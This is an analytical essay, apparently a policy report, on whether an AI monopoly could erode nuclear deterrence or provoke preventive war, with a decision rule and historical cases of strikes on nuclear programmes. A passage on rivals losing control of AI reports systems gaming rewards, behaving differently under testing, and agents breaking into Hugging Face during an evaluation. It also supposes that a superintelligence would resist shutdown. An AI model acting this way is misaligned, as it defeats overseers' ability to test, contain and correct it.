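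Some states have also prepared to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected the loss of the national command. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers and leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among a country's five worst problems.

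### Stopping the missiles in flight

To block a retaliatory strike, a missile defence has to detect the launches, distinguish warheads from decoys and destroy objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, all in about half an hour. Winter-Levy mentions American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and help design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn to recognise decoys using data on the rival's missile tests, and the rival could stage those tests to mislead it.

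The usual objection to missile defence is that interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the side building missiles wins. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the side building interceptors would win, and it could put tens of thousands of them in orbit. But this requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, and Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware only about ten times cheaper. An interceptor would then cost as much as a missile, not counting any decoys the rival added.

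Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and overheads make up 50% to 70% of spending. Eliminating both would make their products two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts, and Pimpale reasonably points out that much of that cost is also engineering and testing.

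Missile defence is a more serious threat when combined with a first strike, because it then only has to stop the missiles that survive. Suppose a strike destroyed 95 of a rival's 100 missiles and the defence had an 80% chance of stopping each of the remaining five. It would stop all five about a third of the time. Those odds are far better than against all 100 missiles, but at least one missile would get through the other two thirds of the time, and no one could know in advance that only five would survive.

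The rival could also use weapons that don't fly a predictable path, such as hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre, or release underwater drones near a port. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon adds that governments fail to keep out huge quantities of drugs, so they might also fail to keep out small nuclear devices that a rival hid in their cities in advance. He is probably right that no defence could confidently rule this out. But hidden bombs would be a terrible way to restore stability, because they deter only if the other side suspects they exist, and any government that suspected this would be frantic to find them.

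### Leaving the weapons alone

Explosive growth would help a would-be conqueror less than it might seem. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they still struggle to make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes. Growth matters more as a way to pay for satellites, interceptors and drones. Better technology doesn't guarantee political control either. Winter-Levy, replying to Hendrycks and others who predict complete dominance, points out that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming technological superiority.

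An AI monopoly could still help its holder win things that the rival wouldn't risk its cities to keep. Amodei suggests that a nuclear-armed state might hesitate to use its weapons against a swarm of drones, even one that could conquer it, because the attack would seem less severe than a nuclear one. The attacker might then call the state's bluff. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, but expects the threat of nuclear use to become more believable as the attacker approaches anything vital. An attacker who took small pieces one at a time would be testing how much it could take before the rival would use nuclear weapons.

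Amodei's most troubling suggestion is that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, without ever creating a clear moment for a nuclear response. A nuclear threat works only against an act that leaders can recognise and attribute, and by the time they recognised this one, they might no longer want to resist. Fearon considers persuasion on that scale fanciful. He expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, which would weaken a state without putting a rival in charge of it. States have had little success using information operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents, which supports his view, but those operations used much weaker tools. A government that already censors its media could also shut out foreign AI systems. This is the hardest way around a nuclear deterrent to rule out, but there is very little evidence that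 it would work.

### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

Most of these replies assume that the rival sees the danger and has time to act. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The Americans never came close to being able to disarm it completely, but the episode shows that even a superpower can take years to fix a vulnerability. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a similar vulnerability might emerge within months.

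A rival could watch the other side build a global missile defence or a network of ocean sensors, and would have years to respond. But it might never notice that better software had begun to find its launchers in images the other side was already collecting. The most dangerous advance would therefore probably be better analysis of existing data. Mobile launchers would be more exposed to this than submarines, but they are also easier to protect, since an army can put up netting and decoys far faster than a navy can design a new submarine.

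The leading state would also need time to test its software, rewrite its war plans and convince its political leaders. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To attack, the president would have to risk American cities on a system that no one had used in war, and be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it alone had the bomb, which is somewhat reassuring, but a rival couldn't count on the same restraint.

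### Partial success and smaller arsenals

Strategists have long disagreed about whether it is worth destroying most of a rival's nuclear weapons if some would survive. Many academics think not, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal could devastate the United States. Others see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and want the ability to limit the damage. The United States has long followed the second view in its policy. It still maintains forces to limit damage, according to a workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

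If limiting the damage from nuclear retaliation has any value, an AI monopoly could matter well before it made a disarming strike safe. In Fearon's auction, a state that expects to lose fewer cities can bid higher, and its rival knows this. Fearon doubts that a modest improvement would tempt leaders into a planned attack. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike first. But his argument is strongest against the possibility of outright conquest, and it is less reassuring to a government that expects to have to back down in crisis after crisis.

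The answer also depends on who the rival is. Lieber and Press (2016) argued that a nuclear war might mean mass slaughter for some pairs of states but not others. Russia has thousands of warheads and China has several hundred, so an attacker would have fewer Chinese weapons to find, and each improvement in AI would bring it closer to finding them all. China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, in what CGSR calls a "strategic breakout". The table suggests that this helps, because going from 300 to 1,000 weapons cuts the chance of a perfect strike from 74% to 37% against an attacker that stops 99.9% of weapons.

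Defense Priorities, an American think tank, observes that North Korea's small arsenal has been enough to deter the United States. If so, China's larger arsenal should be more than enough to deter any attacker with today's technology. North Korea's success is weaker evidence about an attacker with much better sensors, because small arsenals would become vulnerable first. Trying to conquer China would probably still be reckless, but China has less margin than Russia and would have reason to worry sooner.

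Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect states whose deterrent is under threat to take high-risk steps to preserve it. According to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence. Adding warheads and decoys mainly costs money, but other measures are more dangerous. A government that fears for its command network may let junior officers launch without orders from above, and one that fears for its silos may decide to fire on the first warning of an attack. Either change would make a disarming strike harder but would also increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

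## What would have to be true for an attack to look worthwhile

A government that believed a rival's AI monopoly would undo its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack only if it also thought that the monopoly was really coming, that force could prevent it, and that the resulting war would be less bad than the monopoly. In the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examined when leaders might hold these beliefs. They left the technical forecasts to others and considered what would follow politically if progress towards AGI continued.

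In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by carrying them out, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. "Conflict" includes both war and excessive demands that the rival might make once it was stronger. Expected hostility matters a great deal. Britain and Japan would also fall far behind if the United States gained an AI monopoly, but neither is likely to consider bombing data centres in Virginia, because neither expects the United States to attack it or make excessive demands.

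Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios for preventive military action and concluded that war was unlikely, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places a related article by Burdette, Karl Mueller and two others at the low extreme of opinion about the likelihood of preventive war, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. Part of the disagreement is probably about what leaders will come to believe. The key finding, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*), is that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first.

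Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) have similar doubts about preventive war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States took such a risk in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, though its planes could photograph those missiles, and an AI's self-improvement would probably be harder to observe.

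### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

The state that is ahead is more likely to attack than one that is behind. It would have AGI to help it fight, so its attack would be more likely to succeed and the victim's retaliation might do less damage. It would also know what AGI can do, whereas a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. That state could attack early and find that the threat was imaginary, or wait for proof and find that its rival was already too strong to attack.

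On the other hand, the leader has much less to fear than the follower, who could be left with no defence at all. If the follower catches up, each side can threaten the other again, roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union did for forty years. The leader can also try to stay ahead without attacking, such as by working faster or cutting off the follower's supply of chips. In the 1940s the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse rather than fight to keep it.

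The leader has most reason to attack if it thinks its monopoly is fragile, and the follower has most reason if it thinks the monopoly is permanent. If they agreed on how long the monopoly would last, they would probably not both be tempted to attack. Their disagreement is dangerous if each overrates the other, so that the leader expects a copy of its model to appear abroad soon while the follower believes it will never make one.

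Burdette and Demelash's asymmetry is therefore most convincing if AGI has already weakened the follower's ability to retaliate. If the follower could still retaliate, the leader would be risking its own cities to keep an advantage it could probably survive without.

### How sure a leader would have to be

For a state that is behind, the case for attacking comes down to five beliefs:

- The rival is about to gain a lead that is large, arrives quickly and lasts.
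- The rival would use that lead to destroy or subjugate the country.
- Catching up, or copying the rival's AI, would not restore the balance in time.
- Force would stop the rival's project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
- The fighting would stay well short of nuclear war.

Leaders who think any one of these conditions is false usually have a better option than attacking. If the lead will be brief and hard to exploit, they can wait it out. If they can steal the rival's model, doing so is much less dangerous than going to war.

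The rival's intentions are particularly hard to judge. Other states most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the leading state uses its AI to threaten their survival. A government's restraint today is weak evidence that it would not trample others later, since it may be restrained only because it lacks the power to do worse. The government may also change before the state gains a monopoly, or its aims may become more aggressive as dominance gets closer.

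A simple rule shows how the beliefs combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither a published result nor a description of how any government decides. Let q be the chance of ruin if the country does nothing, L the loss that ruin would bring, and s the chance that a strike removes the danger. The strike adds a chance e of nuclear war, with loss N, and other costs k, such as conventional fighting and lost trade. Doing nothing has an expected loss of qL. Striking has an expected loss of (1 − s)qL + eN + k, because the danger remains if the strike fails. The strike looks worthwhile if

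s·q·L > e·N + k.

Suppose a leader considers ruin as bad as nuclear war (L = N), puts the chance of ruin (q) at 50% and the chance of a successful strike (s) at 40%, and ignores the other costs (k = 0). The strike then looks worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war is below 20%. The table gives this limit for other values of q and s, with L = N and k = 0.

| Chance of ruin without a strike (q) | Limit on e if s = 20% | Limit on e if s = 40% | Limit on e if s = 80% |
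|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% | 36% | 72% |

A leader would have to be very confident to reach the bottom row, because q depends on several of the beliefs at once. Suppose a leader thinks the rival's project has a 70% chance of succeeding. The leader also gives a 70% chance to each later step if the earlier ones happen: the lead is decisive, it lasts long enough to matter, and the rival uses it to ruin the country. This leader should put the chance of ruin at only 24%. With s at 40%, the limit on the chance of nuclear war falls to just under 10%. At 90% for each step, the limit would be 26%. Someone who is convinced of one step may well be convinced of them all, so leaders could reach very different estimates of the chance of ruin from the same intelligence.

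Some of the rule's assumptions also make an attack look more worthwhile than it would be. The rule assumes that a failed strike leaves the danger unchanged, but a rival that had just survived an attack would have more reason to use its AI against the attacker. If failure raised the chance of ruin from 50% to 70%, the limit in the first example would drop from 20% to 8%. Many people would also rather live under foreign domination than fight a nuclear war. If they counted domination as half as bad as nuclear war, the original 20% limit would drop to 10%.

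Patell and Guest derive a related threshold for a rival that trusts the leading state's present government but fears that it will become more aggressive. The rival holds back unless the chance of that change exceeds its losses from a preventive war divided by its losses from domination. If it would lose a tenth as much from war as from domination, any chance above 10% would justify attacking. Patell and Guest assume that the war works. If it had only a 40% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 25%.

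The same rule can test whether a leader would attack to keep its monopoly. Suppose AGI raises the leader's chance of success to 80%, but the leader sees only a 5% chance of ruin if the follower catches up. It should attack only if the chance of nuclear war is below 4%. The risk might be that low if the leader had already used its monopoly to disarm the follower, but an ordinary lead in AI would not reduce it that far.

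### Whether a lead would come fast and last

National leaders have more reason to expect rapid change now than when Burdette and Demelash wrote, because AI already does much of the work of building its successors. But however fast AI progresses, a lead grows only if the country ahead improves faster than the one behind.

Suppose that the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 3.6 months in both countries. A developer that is six months behind will stay six months behind, and its models will complete tasks about a third as long as the leader's can. If the follower's doubling time were five months, the leader's advantage would grow from about threefold to about sixfold in a year.

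Automated AI research could have that effect if the leader's models were good enough to replace its researchers. If people still had to direct the research, the gap would probably open more slowly. Turning a lead in models into power would also take time. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Clark, summarising Burdette and Demelash, explains that the risk of an attack falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up.

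There is also little evidence so far that a lead would last. Chinese developers are still only some months behind American ones after years of chip controls, partly because they can copy American work. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. That limit is important because a thief can quickly copy a model but not the data centres needed to run it, and the American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models.

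A leader might also lose some of its advantage by moving too fast. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, and argues that a country's gains from AI will depend on what is left after accidents, misuse and disruption. If a country rushed to build AGI and then had to keep shutting it down, it might not stay ahead for long.

A lasting monopoly is possible, but the case for expecting one depends mostly on computing power and on how far AI takes over AI research. A rival would have more reason for alarm if the gap began to widen while progress was speeding up. Even a short lead could be dangerous if the leader was ready to use it at once, but less so if new weapons and sensors took longer to build than the rival took to catch up.

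### If the rival loses control of its AI

A government might also attack because it feared its rival could not control its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues raise both this fear and the fear of domination when they doubt that rivals would accept "an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (omnicide is the death of everyone).

Developers train an AI system by rewarding it for doing what they want, but they largely don't know why it does it, and it may behave differently outside training. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that knowingly break rules to get rewards and to others that change their behaviour when they can tell they are being tested. In one incident they cite, from July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A superintelligence with goals of its own might harm people merely by taking resources they need, and it would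 have a strong incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues do not treat this outcome as certain. The July break-in gave foreign governments a public example of a leading developer failing to contain its systems, though it was far from a superintelligence escaping control.

The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI does not depend on the rival's intentions. A promise not to dominate anyone doesn't help if nobody will control the AI. Stealing the model doesn't help either, because the thief would face the same danger. Even a project well behind the leader's could seem worth attacking if its developers were careless enough. This fear also adds to the fear of domination. Under the rule above, a 30% chance of domination and a 20% chance of losing control if domination does not happen give a 44% chance of ruin.

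Katzke and Futerman argue that both dangers are greatest in the same circumstances. They think a decisive advantage would require extremely rapid progress, which in theory also makes losing control most likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it.

The builder therefore has its own reason to stop, so a settlement is easier to imagine than when one state fears conquest by another. If the builder believed the warning about runaway AI, nobody would need to attack it. Otherwise, it would probably regard the warning as a pretext for holding it back, particularly if the attacker was still running a similar project. Destroying one of several dangerous projects would also leave most of the danger in place.

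The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) tries to avoid this by making the prohibition general. Its Article XII would permit "Protective Actions", such as narrowly targeted air strikes, against a state that kept developing superintelligence after all diplomacy had failed, and would require a review of each action to guard against abuse. The drafters want force to be available against those who wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. A state that held that view would be the least likely to accept the strike as protection and the most likely to retaliate.

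### Whether more certainty would help

In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone" in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or which actions they would not tolerate. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. States could at least count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is hidden in private code and data. She would therefore prefer a quick transition to AGI, as long as governments could follow it through published test results and the amount of computing power that developers use. AGI might also help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret their actions.

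Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause a war neither side wants, because two governments that misjudge AI's military value may each expect to win. But more certainty helps only if leaders learn that the danger is smaller than they thought. A leader who puts the chance of ruin at 50% may learn that it is 5%, or that it is 95%. In the bargaining model, a quick transition also makes a peaceful deal harder to reach, because more of the shift in power happens in a short time.

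Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which competition tends to discourage. She admits that a state that discloses its progress may lose ground if its rival does not. Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks that racing leads developers to neglect safety and security, so a faster race would bring more accidents as well as less doubt. The two would also have given a leader in 2025 very different ideas of how long there was to decide. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

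### What to tell leaders

People who want their country to race for superintelligence typically argue that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that no well-informed state could let a rival get there first. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival who accepted both claims would have grounds to attack the country's project. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The country might try to keep the project secret, though it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win the race, in which case the country might well lose.

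Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that war is especially plausible if a state will not, or cannot, credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Together these arguments provide a motive for an attack, but a leader could accept the case for racing and still find that a strike was too likely to fail or to start a nuclear war. Racing costs money, while attacking a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of cities. Katzke and Futerman respond that an attacker might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They think these options could make an attack more likely, since it would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

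Clark points out that if Burdette and Demelash are right, convincing leaders of how powerful AI may become makes them more likely to attack. This is uncomfortable for anyone who advises a government on AI, since most people would say that leaders should know. Exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI provide a little evidence for the effect. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, where someone might ask whether an attack would work. However, an aggressive response need not be a military one, and people in an exercise risk nothing.

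Keeping quiet would be a bad way out of the dilemma. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war, but may also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Silence also wouldn't last. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will track American progress closely, partly through espionage, so it should usually judge the threat fairly accurately. It could still misjudge the threat, because influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they might realise it only when the United States is far ahead and there is little time to think.

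Advisers could instead tell leaders about the whole problem well before a crisis, including how short leads in AI have been so far, how easily a strike might achieve only a delay, and how a nuclear-armed rival could respond. A leader who has heard only that AI will decide the balance of power knows a reason to attack but none of these reasons against it.

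## What attacks on nuclear programmes show

Leaders have faced a similar choice each time a rival came close to building a nuclear bomb. They usually decided not to attack, even when they were much stronger. The few who did attack almost always chose countries without nuclear weapons, and experts still dispute how long some of those attacks delayed the programmes.

### Programmes that nobody attacked

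From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make the bomb before it became a threat. President Truman never adopted the idea. America had only 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In 1949 a secret military study, the Harmon report, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Many officials also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. They also believed they had more time than they did, because American analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

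Some Americans kept arguing for preventive strikes in the 1950s, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The government rejected the idea in its main strategy review of 1950, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In 1953 Eisenhower privately wondered whether he might have to start a war, but the next year he approved a policy that ruled out preventive war. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons, at least against America's allies.

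A government that feared a rival's AI monopoly today would be closer to Stalin's position than Truman's. Stalin did not attack the American laboratories, which his air force could hardly reach. His spies stole the design of the bomb, his scientists copied it in a crash programme, and in the meantime he could threaten Western Europe with his army. The Soviet Union caught up within a few years, as he had reason to expect.

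In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme. According to Fuhrmann, their options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of a strike, which would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. China tested one the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium, so a strike based on their intelligence might have concentrated on the wrong plants.

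China had a small nuclear arsenal by 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it would not welcome one. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was bluffing. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that autumn, and they agreed to border talks. But they kept their weapons and soon began to repair relations with the United States, which was a poor result for Moscow.

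The United States came closer to attacking North Korea in 1994, after inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The Pentagon was confident it could destroy the main site at Yongbyon. But its planners estimated that a war would kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in the first 90 days, and much of Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang for talks that led to a deal, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of two reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, although North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

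### Two strikes on single reactors

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel thought would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, but Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back at the time.

Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later, and defenders of the raid give it some of the credit. Critics say Osirak was a poor route to a bomb, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. They also argue that the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. Iraq began trying to enrich uranium in secret, and the political scientist Dan Reiter reports that the programme grew from about 400 scientists to about 7,000. After the Gulf War, inspectors found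 a much larger effort than Western intelligence had known about. The raid closed one route to a bomb, but the 1991 war and the inspections that followed did more to end the programme.

The strongest example in favour of preventive strikes is Israel's attack on Syria. In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared "severe blowback", so he declined, and Israel bombed the reactor alone. Few governments objected. Syria didn't retaliate, and there is no good evidence that it tried to rebuild. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president not to respond. Syria also had only one important site and relied on foreign help that it could not easily replace. Nobody can say how long the strike would have delayed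 Syria's programme, because civil war broke out in 2011.

### Iran, from sabotage to war

Iran had more sites, more trained people and its own supply of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The malicious program Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of how long this delayed Iran's programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the machines and later built many more. It did not start a war, but American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks and on Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

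For a while, diplomacy did more than attacks to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. American officials calculated that the 2015 nuclear agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors checked that Iran complied. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then enriched uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% that bombs normally use.

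Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. American intelligence had estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it chose to. After the strikes the estimate was nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). By these estimates, the attack added about six months. Iran has not tested a weapon since, but that doesn't show the delay was longer, because the estimates count from when Iran decides to build a bomb, and it denies having decided to.

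Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the twelve days of fighting. Its reply to the United States was milder, an attack that caused no casualties and that Iran had reportedly warned the Americans about, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. The political reaction was more damaging. ISW's *Iran Update, June 26, 2025* (2025) records that, two days after the ceasefire, Iran's Guardian Council approved a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The agency had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

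The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two months later, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Arab News attributes this partly to the American strikes' concentration on conventional forces and partly to a shortage of major nuclear sites that could still be bombed easily and safely. Inspectors had not verified the whereabouts of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

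Iran's retaliation did far more harm this time. It severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that by late August the war was reducing American military stocks and political support. A June memorandum was supposed to end the fighting, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes stalled talks, continuing strikes and an American naval blockade in early December.

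There are also signs that Iran has become more determined. *Western Analysts* (The Yeshiva World, June 2026) reports that Western officials thought Iran was more likely than before the first strikes to pursue a bomb in secret. American intelligence agencies judged in July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief said in December that the country would rebuild the damaged installations, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (PressTV, 2026). Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites is stronger evidence than his statement, since PressTV is Iranian state media and officials have a reason to sound defiant.

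The attacks may have achieved more than the estimates suggest. David Albright, a former inspector quoted by Arab News, thinks Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. American officials say Iran is also less able to defend its sites if it rushes to build one. But the attackers now know less about the programme, and may have to keep attacking it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identified a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

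### What the statistics add

Well-known cases can mislead, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do this when they thought the other country might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it had one.

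A history of violent conflict between the two countries was one of the strongest warning signs of an attack. Its coefficient in Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original code and data. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the model is right.

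Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, but in Fuhrmann's own case histories these fears sometimes do. Fear of military retaliation helped to dissuade the United States from attacking in 1964 and 1994, and India dropped a plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation. The findings may differ because the dataset includes serious plans as well as actual strikes. Governments may draw up plans because they fear a rival, then decide whether to carry them out based on the likely consequences. The dataset also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it can't be used to test whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would have stopped an attacker.

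Evidence is mixed on whether attacks on nuclear programmes work. Across 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, those in peacetime caused modest delays. Those in wartime were less effective, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest legal case. Bas and Coe's model of a hidden programme suggests that a rival will usually prefer to wait until the programme seems close to success. By then, an attack is easier to justify but may come too late to do much good.

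Schub (2017) finds in *Unfair Fights* that preventive conflict over an emerging nuclear capability is more likely when one side starts out much stronger than the other. Countries that are nearly equal are less likely to fight, even if one is about to overtake the other. This is mildly reassuring about the United States and China, although a large lead in AI might eventually make them less equal. Statistical studies of countries that could build a bomb but haven't done so give conflicting results on whether that ability protects them from attack.

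### How far the pattern carries to AI

Nuclear weapons have protected their owners well. No state has launched a peacetime attack on a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist who thought the spread of the bomb could keep the peace, found preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states hard to imagine. Fuhrmann replies that governments have considered them, and that Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear plant in the 1991 Gulf War, though none came close to hitting it. A peacetime attack on an American or Chinese AI project would have no direct precedent. The closest is the Soviet threat of 1969, which Moscow never carried out.

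States with a nuclear monopoly have a less reassuring record. The United States let its monopoly lapse, but Israel, which most experts believe has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, has attacked three countries in its region to stop them from getting the bomb. This gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. Israel seems to have acted differently from the United States because its targets were weak enough to attack. The United States held back in the 1940s partly because it had few bombs and the Soviet army could overrun Europe. A state with an AI monopoly might not face such obstacles, particularly against a rival without nuclear weapons.

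Other patterns may not apply to AI. Fuhrmann observes that strikes on countries without nuclear weapons have always hit non-democracies, and suggests that foreign governments trust democracies more. If the same held for AI, China might be a more likely target than the United States. But most of the attackers were democracies, and there is little reason to think American elections would reassure Chinese leaders.

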